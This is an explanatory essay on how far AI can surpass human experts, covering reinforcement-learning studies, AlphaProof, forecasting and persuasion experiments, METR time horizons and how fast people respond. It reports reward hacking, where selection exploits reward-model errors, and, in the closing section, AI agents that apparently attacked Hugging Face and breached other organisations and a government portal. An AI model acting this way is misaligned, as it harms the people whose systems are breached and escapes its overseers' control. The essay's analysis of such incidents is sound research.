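Another model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition before training and 19 after it, all among the original 23. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the successful solutions to the hardest problems in an easier test and found that the untrained model had a valid argument for 24 out of 25. They conclude that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

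The paper's own figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Of the six training methods compared on those 821 problems, three scored slightly above the untrained model at 256 attempts, and on an easier set all six did. Training clearly added little at 256 attempts, but whether it lowered the score depended on the method and the length of training.

### Longer training and the evidence of 2026

One reply was that the training runs were too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA reported training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, with periodic resets to keep its answers varied. Its one-attempt scores rose by 15 points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. These scores can't settle the dispute, but a companion paper, *ProRL* by Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025), also measured success over many attempts. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded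 where the original had failed on every attempt. On some mathematics tests, its many-attempt scores fell, as in Yue's study. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the falling scores to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it does narrow the model's answers and can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the average one-attempt score on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the model had never solved in 256 attempts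 became solvable, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before.

This is evidence that the training can add something, though not much. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the untrained model may already have been able to produce some of the "new" solutions. Chen and colleagues also designed a method that concentrates on unsolved problems. At 256 attempts it raised the score on a 2025 competition from 53% to 63%, or three more problems out of 30, but on three larger tests it roughly matched the untrained model.

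Problems just out of a model's reach usually give it nothing to learn from, because if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by giving the model about 20 worked solutions to such problems in each of three rounds, followed by ordinary training. Scores at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary training alone lowered them by half a point. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the result fits Yue's finding about distillation and the opposing view equally well.

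Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can learn to combine skills they already have. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training let models progress from two-part combinations to longer ones, but only if they had seen some combinations beforehand. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, little gain on most combinations of them, and almost no success on problems that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning on combining skills as less well understood, and separates three possible obstacles: longer chains of steps, switching between skills, and steps that depend on distant ones. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), it is unclear how far models can learn completely new skills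 in this way.

Two studies of the networks' internal workings also disagree, but they examined different things, so both could be right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero at the start of training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final choice of words but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

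### Why greater reliability may be enough

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved. It cites a proof that no method of this type can make progress on a problem if the starting model never produces a correct answer. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so "never" here means "too rarely to happen in practice". The distinction between reliability and ability therefore matters much less for long tasks.

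A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 60% of the time would complete the whole task about once in 10²² attempts. If training on shorter tasks raised its success rate on each step to 99%, it would complete the whole task 37% of the time. The training would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model could then complete a task it would almost never have completed before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, with experiments, that practice on solvable sub-tasks can build chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. A pass@k test with 256 attempts at competition problems provides little evidence about tasks this long.

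Yue and colleagues compare a trained model with its own starting point, while the no-ceiling claim compares it with people. If a starting model has read most of mathematics and could produce an original proof once in a million attempts, training that made the proof likely would take the model beyond people without adding any ability as Yue and colleagues define it.

Most published comparisons use models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained on fairly small sets of problems. The leading companies train much larger models for much longer and rarely publish comparisons with the starting model. The small experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model learned in pre-training, but weak evidence about where the largest systems will stop improving.

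### Systems that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems runs out, so several groups have had models write new ones. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, uses no outside problems. One model writes short programs and turns them into three kinds of puzzle: predict the output from the program and its input, find an input that gives a given output, or work out the program from examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers.

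The same model both proposes and solves the puzzles. If it solves a share s of its attempts at a puzzle, the reward for proposing that puzzle is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The reward is highest for puzzles that the model can only just solve, so they act somewhat like a well-matched opponent in self-play. A programming model with 7 billion parameters improved by about ten points on average across mathematics and programming tests, and did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It was still far below the best people in both mathematics and programming.

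*R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, extends the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language. One copy of a model writes problems for another to solve. No program can check the answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The researchers estimate that these answers were right 79% of the time in the first round but only 63% by the third, because the problems had become harder. Training improved the model for a few rounds and then made it worse, as more of the answers it learned from were wrong.

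Even a system with a perfect checker still needs useful problems to practice on. In Go, beating a strong opponent is itself the goal, but an invented puzzle can be difficult merely because it is long and convoluted, and getting better at such puzzles may not help with anything else. Nobody has found an automatic measure of which problems are worth solving, so these systems tend to improve at the kinds of puzzle their designers specified.

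### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to repeating AlphaZero in mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes the system. A language model translated about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, using a tree search based on AlphaZero's, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem was still a valid exercise, since Lean could check a proof of the statement as written.

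For a very hard problem, the system generates many variations, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trains on those before trying again. This gives it easier steps towards the original problem when it would otherwise have no successes to learn from.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined 28 points were one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean. AlphaProof then needed two to three days for each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six. It failed on both combinatorics problems, which often require inventing a construction or strategy that is awkward to express formally.

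AlphaProof can search for a proof only after somebody has stated the problem in terms that Lean's library contains. The library covers much of undergraduate mathematics but only part of current research, and AlphaProof is not rewarded for inventing useful new concepts. A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Both missed the same problem, which was again in combinatorics.

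### Results at the edge of what people can do

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its Tier 4 problems can take specialists weeks to solve. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last one that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated. The result calls for some caution because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, and because the tests check final answers, not proofs. Still, hardly any mathematician could solve most of these problems alone, since they come from so many fields.

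The author of each of those problems knew the answer. Problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test of going beyond what people know, because many are still open. In a run with a fixed budget, Epoch got solutions to 2 of 68 Erdős problems that mathematicians had not solved, or 3%. The contrast with 97.6% suggests that current systems are much better at finding answers that experts have already found than at solving problems that experts have failed to solve, although a larger budget might narrow the gap.

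In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model it had not released had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, including a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. Many come with Lean proofs, which anyone can check. OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

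As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent confirmation of the Navier–Stokes result. For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the text and that the result is new and worthwhile. The rest need ordinary review, which can take months or years for a long proof. Because the list includes only successes, it can't be used to calculate a success rate like Epoch's 2 out of 68. But if even a small fraction of the manuscripts contain substantial new theorems, a system that began with human text has proved results that people had not.

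Anthropic reports a similar rise in programming. It asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would take four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show that the model beats the best engineers, because Anthropic has not said how far an expert would get in a week or a month.

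### Where no automatic check exists

A program can check all of these results to some degree, by comparing answers, verifying Lean proofs or timing code. The same kinds of check supply the training signal, so the strongest evidence of superhuman work comes from the fields where the training method works best.

Elsewhere, developers usually rely on a reward model, a network that predicts people's preferences. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the weakness of this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the smaller models rated highly and asked the large one how good those answers really were. The true quality closely followed

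quality gained = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and by α/β the whole gain has gone. Beyond the peak, selection increasingly favours answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

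A system trained on human judgement can somewhat exceed human ability, because people can often recognise a better essay or plan than they could produce. But the margin is probably small where quality is hard to judge, as in a long legal strategy. In persuasion and forecasting, researchers can compare AI with experts by their eventual real-world results, without needing a program that checks the reasoning.

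In science, experiments can test an AI's ideas, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Dharna and colleagues describe an algorithm that proposed quantum-optics experiments that looked impossible but later worked. They argue that researchers can use surprising suggestions from AI if those suggestions are rigorously tested. They also report many systems that earned a high reward without doing what their designers wanted. Laboratory tests can expose such failures, but far more slowly than a proof checker.

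## How long AI takes to pass experts, and how far above them it can go

How suddenly AI passes experts at a task depends partly on how much people differ in skill. The human range for a task is the span of performance from a beginner to the best living person. If the range is narrow, a steadily improving system will cross it quickly, and may far surpass people soon after they begin to find it useful.

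### The width of the human range

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He drew intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left-hand end, the last two almost touching. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain structures and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the drawing at a 2006 conference and told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

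The post is about the design of brains and doesn't predict how fast AI will improve. But if the effort of building a mind is also assumed to depend on its position along this line, an AI that took decades to reach the village idiot's level would pass Einstein soon afterwards. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found this intuitively persuasive but hard to reconcile with the historical record in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He also thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers, which suggested a wide range of human ability even in a task that suits the human brain.

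The record came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress to learn what to expect from AI. The group's *The range of human intelligence* argues that human performance varies enormously even though human brains are nearly identical. In one study of laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. These differences partly reflect training and motivation, so they don't measure intelligence alone.

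Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains why people with similar brains can differ so much in ability. Every generation acquires new genetic mutations, many of them slightly harmful, and natural selection takes time to remove them. People would therefore vary in ability whether brains were easy or hard to design. A car with a faulty spark plug is almost identical to one that works, but an engineer can't infer from this how hard it would be to build a faster car. The argument weakens Yudkowsky's inference that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly because human brains are so similar. Grace acknowledges that it also makes wide variation among people poor evidence for a slow crossing.

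AI may not pass experts at everything at once. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that AI will probably combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within the same field. KataGo, for example, beats professionals at Go but lost to an amateur's trick. It is therefore easier to date when AI passes experts at a single task than when it passes them overall.

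### The historical record

For each task, AI Impacts looked for the date when a program first performed like a human beginner and the date when one first matched or passed the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
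| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The starting dates are less reliable than the end dates. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date of 1957 from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave a program of that year a rating of about 800 without citing a source. Its end date is 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one short match doesn't establish a higher rating. Ending the count at that match would still give 40 years.

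Chess programs neither stalled nor leapt ahead once they had passed the best human players. The same Swedish list begins in 1984 with a program rated 1,631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, so programs gained about 31 points a year from 1957 to 1984. They gained about 58 a year from 1984 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3,558. Part of these gains came from faster computers. At 58 points a year, programs would have needed nearly eight years to cover even the 450 points between an international master (2,400) and Kasparov.

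In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before cancer forced him to withdraw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* therefore treats Chinook as close to the best player rather than clearly better. It is also unclear whether AI has passed the best StarCraft players. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, but he ranked about thirteenth in that year's championship standings. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can.

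The estimate that AI took three years to go from beating amateurs to beating an expert at image recognition depends on weak human baselines. In ImageNet, a contestant gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. The expert baseline, an error rate of 5.1%, came from one person who had practised on a few hundred images. A neural network beat the amateurs in 2012 with 15.3%, and another beat the expert in 2015 with 4.5%. People don't train for years to sort ImageNet photographs, so the best recorded human performance may be far below what people could achieve.

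The gap between a beginner and a grandmaster in chess reflects decades of study as well as talent, while Yudkowsky was comparing people's natural ability. If everybody studied chess full time for ten years, the human range would probably be much narrower. The crossing times in the table are therefore longer than they would be for natural ability alone, but they do show how much time passed between a program's first competent play and its victory over experts.

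One example outside games is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs of the retina. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* states that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it. But by the dates she gives, they took twenty years to cross what looks like a small part of the human range. The earliest program she found, from 1996, detected 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. In 2016, a Google program reached 97.5% and 93.4%. The ophthalmologists used for comparison averaged 82% and 95%.

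### Thirty years, two years or a day and a half

The time AI took to pass humans at Go can be measured in three ways, with very different results. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human players. DeepMind took about two years, from October 2015 to October 2017, to go from first beating a professional to being clearly better than every human player. In 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to playing better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

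Each figure measures a different process. The 30 years include the time people took to invent search methods and neural networks and to build fast enough computers. The two years cover improvements to a design that already worked. The 36 hours cover only running a finished design on hardware DeepMind already owned. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* excludes AlphaZero's hours for this reason, since Go and chess programs had reached a low human level decades earlier. It concedes that the leap through self-play may be more relevant to forecasts about transformative AI.

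For someone trying to prepare, the figure that matters depends on what came before the new system. Go programs had played at amateur level for nearly three decades, but that record was a poor guide to how long they would take to pass experts, because the method changed. In chess, extrapolating from the ratings of 1984 would have given a much better forecast.

Language models have so far improved more like chess programs than like AlphaGo Zero. A training run lasts months, but developers have released a long series of models within the human range, each somewhat better than the last. This gives people some warning, as long as the next model uses a similar method and its developers don't keep it secret.

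### What test scores hide

Language models can go from well below human level to well above it very quickly. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC Prize's original coloured-grid puzzles, rose from about 3% to above 90% in the 14 months between May 2025 and July 2026. The average person in ARC Prize's tests scored 60%.

A score on ARC Prize's test can't show whether AI is better than the best people. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and nobody can score more than 100%. Any test with a maximum score has this problem, because it leaves little room to record differences between very strong performers.

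Suppose that a test measured chess players only by their results against beginners. By the Elo formula, Magnus Carlsen, at his record rating of 2,882, would score 99.9994% against someone rated 800. The best program of 2020, at 3,558, would score 99.99999%. The test would rate them as equals, yet the same formula gives the program about 98% of the points in a match against Carlsen. (The ratings come from different lists, so this is approximate.)

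Scores can also make steady progress look sudden. A player who gained 100 Elo points a year against an opponent of fixed strength would take about seven years to go from scoring 0.05% to 3%, then ten more to reach 90%. The percentage would barely move at first, then rise rapidly. Going from 90% to 99.9% would take another eight years and look like a plateau. This is a reason to distrust the shape of such curves, though it doesn't explain away the rise on ARC-AGI-2, which happened in little more than one year.

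In some tests, the experts' own judgments determine the correct answers. The retinopathy studies graded each doctor and program against the pooled opinion of several specialists, so a program would lose marks for correctly detecting something the specialists had missed. FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers can be checked, but it also has a maximum score.

### Irreducible error

Chess programs have climbed more than 600 rating points above the best people and were still improving in 2020, but draughts leaves much less room above the best human play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Tinsley had already drawn six games in a row against a program near his own level. A better program can't beat somebody who makes no mistakes, though it can still win more often against weaker players.

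Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is a misleading example because few real-world tasks leave as much room to surpass people. They think trained people are already close to the irreducible error in many tasks, which is the error that remains for any predictor because the outcome is partly random or depends on unavailable facts. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

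A biased coin shows how the limit works. Suppose that it lands heads with probability p, and a forecaster gives heads a probability of q. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, somebody who knows nothing and says 50% has an average penalty of 0.25. A good forecaster who says 60% has a penalty of 0.22, and a perfect one who says 70% has 0.21, which is less than 5% lower. If they only have to call heads or tails, the good and perfect forecasters should both always call heads, and they will be right 70% of the time.

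But the limit depends on what information the forecaster can get. Someone who could film each throw and calculate the landing might be 95% sure of the result every time, and would have an average penalty of about 0.05. Showing that the outcomes of elections or wars look random to people therefore doesn't show that people are near the limit, because a system that read more sources might face a lower one.

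In competition, a slight advantage in accuracy can also bring large gains in money or power, even when there is little accuracy left to gain. Suppose the good forecaster offers bets on heads that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, and the perfect forecaster stakes a quarter of her money on each throw. Heads increases her money by a sixth, and tails reduces it by a quarter. After 100 throws with 70 heads, she has nearly nine times what she started with.

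### Forecasting

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still better than AI. It projected that AI might pass its wider group of users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Parity here means the difference was too small to detect statistically, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

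On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, over about four months, hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, an individual developer in Texas, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

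The ranking doesn't show how far ahead the winner was. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world, and Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches. The scoring also favoured entrants whose forecasts stayed close to the truth for longest. A program can easily check the news and revise its forecasts all day, so some of its advantage may come from frequent updating rather than better judgement.

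Financial results are harder to interpret. One developer behind the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and among many traders a few will do extremely well by luck. The start-up FutureSearch had gained 6% on $100,000 since June, a more ordinary result over too short a period to prove much.

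Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has reached parity but not a meaningful lead. It looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, because AI caught up quickly and nobody knows how much further accuracy can rise. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore far from the limit of accuracy. It is unclear whether superforecasters are near it, but a system that became much more accurate than them would show that they aren't.

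Some kinds of forecasting remain harder for AI. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that researchers still expected the best superforecasters to be ahead. AI systems are also too new for anyone to judge their forecasts over several years.

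Even when AI is only as accurate as human forecasters, it is far faster and cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. AI can therefore make many more forecasts in a day, even if irreducible error limits how accurate each one can be.

### Persuasion

Research on persuasion has compared AI with strong human persuaders and measured the margin between them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat about something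 unrelated, without telling them which kind of partner they had.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
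|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, the best human persuader shifted opinions by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Debaters with years of competitive experience shifted opinions by less than four points more than ordinary members of the public did, so AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over the public.

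In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. That makes AI more than three times as effective, although the paper's abstract gives "nearly 3x". The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of about 15 pence is much more certain.

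AI's advantage in changing opinions came mainly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. AI was apparently no better than a debater at choosing what to say in 50 words. As with the speed of AlphaStar's commands, whether AI counts as superhuman here depends on whether it is allowed to work faster than a person.

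That advantage matters in practice, even if it seems unfair, because nobody will limit a real chatbot to human typing speed. But it may not carry over to spoken conversation, where a listener can follow only so many words a minute and an AI that spoke at a normal pace would lose much of its advantage in volume. The experiments also prevented people from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign's staff could normally do.

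Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The donation experiment no longer showed a detectable difference after four and a half months. A lead that lasts a few days could still matter just before an election, but a single conversation with either an AI or a human seems to leave little permanent change.

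These results are evidence against the broad idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. They don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Participants who changed their minds about the pension age gave up nothing, and those who gave away part of a £1 bonus lost very little and may have been glad to help. A proper test would require participants to risk something they would badly miss, such as their savings, and ethics committees would probably not approve it.

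## Whether people have time to respond

Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that, without deliberate intervention, nothing ensures that events will move slowly enough for people to react easily. He gave no measurements, but some now exist. Evaluators have tracked the improvement of AI models for several years, and a series of incidents in 2026 showed how long companies and governments take to notice a problem and act on it.

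### Four clocks

Four processes matter here, and they run at different speeds:

1. The actions of a deployed system take seconds to days.
2. Gains in ability within one training run take hours for a board game and months for a large language model.
3. Progress from one generation of models to the next takes a few months.
4. The response of companies and governments takes anything from days to years.

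AlphaGo Zero's rise past top human play in 36 hours shows how fast a system can improve within one training run. If a general AI system improved that fast, its developers could start a run on Friday evening and have a system far beyond them on Sunday morning. But Go is poor evidence about the other three clocks. A Go program does nothing outside its game, people took two years to get from the first AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, and nobody had to respond to either program quickly.

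How quickly people must respond depends on the danger. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, its operators have to notice and stop it while it is acting. They have little time, because agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks the agents complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A law on what models may do has to take effect before developers have built several newer generations of models. If a model's ability jumped during training, only the company could respond, because nobody outside would know. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and the public learned of them in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

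### The measured pace

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress between model generations. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and times them. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

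A horizon of two hours doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, or do whatever a person can do in that time. The tasks come from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can check. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so they took longer than somebody who already knew the project would. Models also perform unevenly on tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

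*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between those two figures, at 4.2 months from the UK's AI Security Institute, using an 80% success rate, and roughly four months from Anthropic.

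The 89-day figure may be too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed probably happened because difficulty rises so little in this range.

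In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which means the horizon doubled about every 113 days. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent estimates by up to about a fifth. With the largest correction, the doubling time would be about 130 days, so four months seems a reasonable central figure for tasks of this kind.

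METR has had trouble measuring the newest models. In May 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Once a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on only a few results.

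In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's attempt to deal with this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse where the work required judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

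### What a delay costs

If the horizon doubles every T days and a response takes D days, the horizon grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(D/T)

A doubling time of 89 days means about 4.1 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 17 (2^4.1). The table gives the growth for several delays.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
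| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Three months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| One year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| Two years | 295 times | 64 times | 13 times |

Suppose that a legislature writes a rule for models that can do an hour's work, and the rule takes effect a year later. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, the rule will apply to models that can do eight hours' work. The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a delay of two weeks, but for a delay of two years it matters more than anything else, and an estimate that could be 13 or 295 is of little use for planning.

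The formula also works only if the trend continues. It measures task length, so a model with eight times the horizon isn't eight times as harmful, and by Fithian's analysis, how far ahead it is may depend on where it falls on the scale. Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by writing rules that don't depend on a particular level of ability, such as a duty to report every serious incident.

### How quickly people have responded

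The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran from July 11 to July 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, a week too late to stop it, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Detailed reports from OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood followed on August 26.

Other incidents took longer to discover. OpenAI learned only in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed on June 18, and the government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after the access. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that dated back to April. In these cases most of the time passed before people knew that something had happened, so better monitoring might have helped, but a faster decision process would not have helped much.

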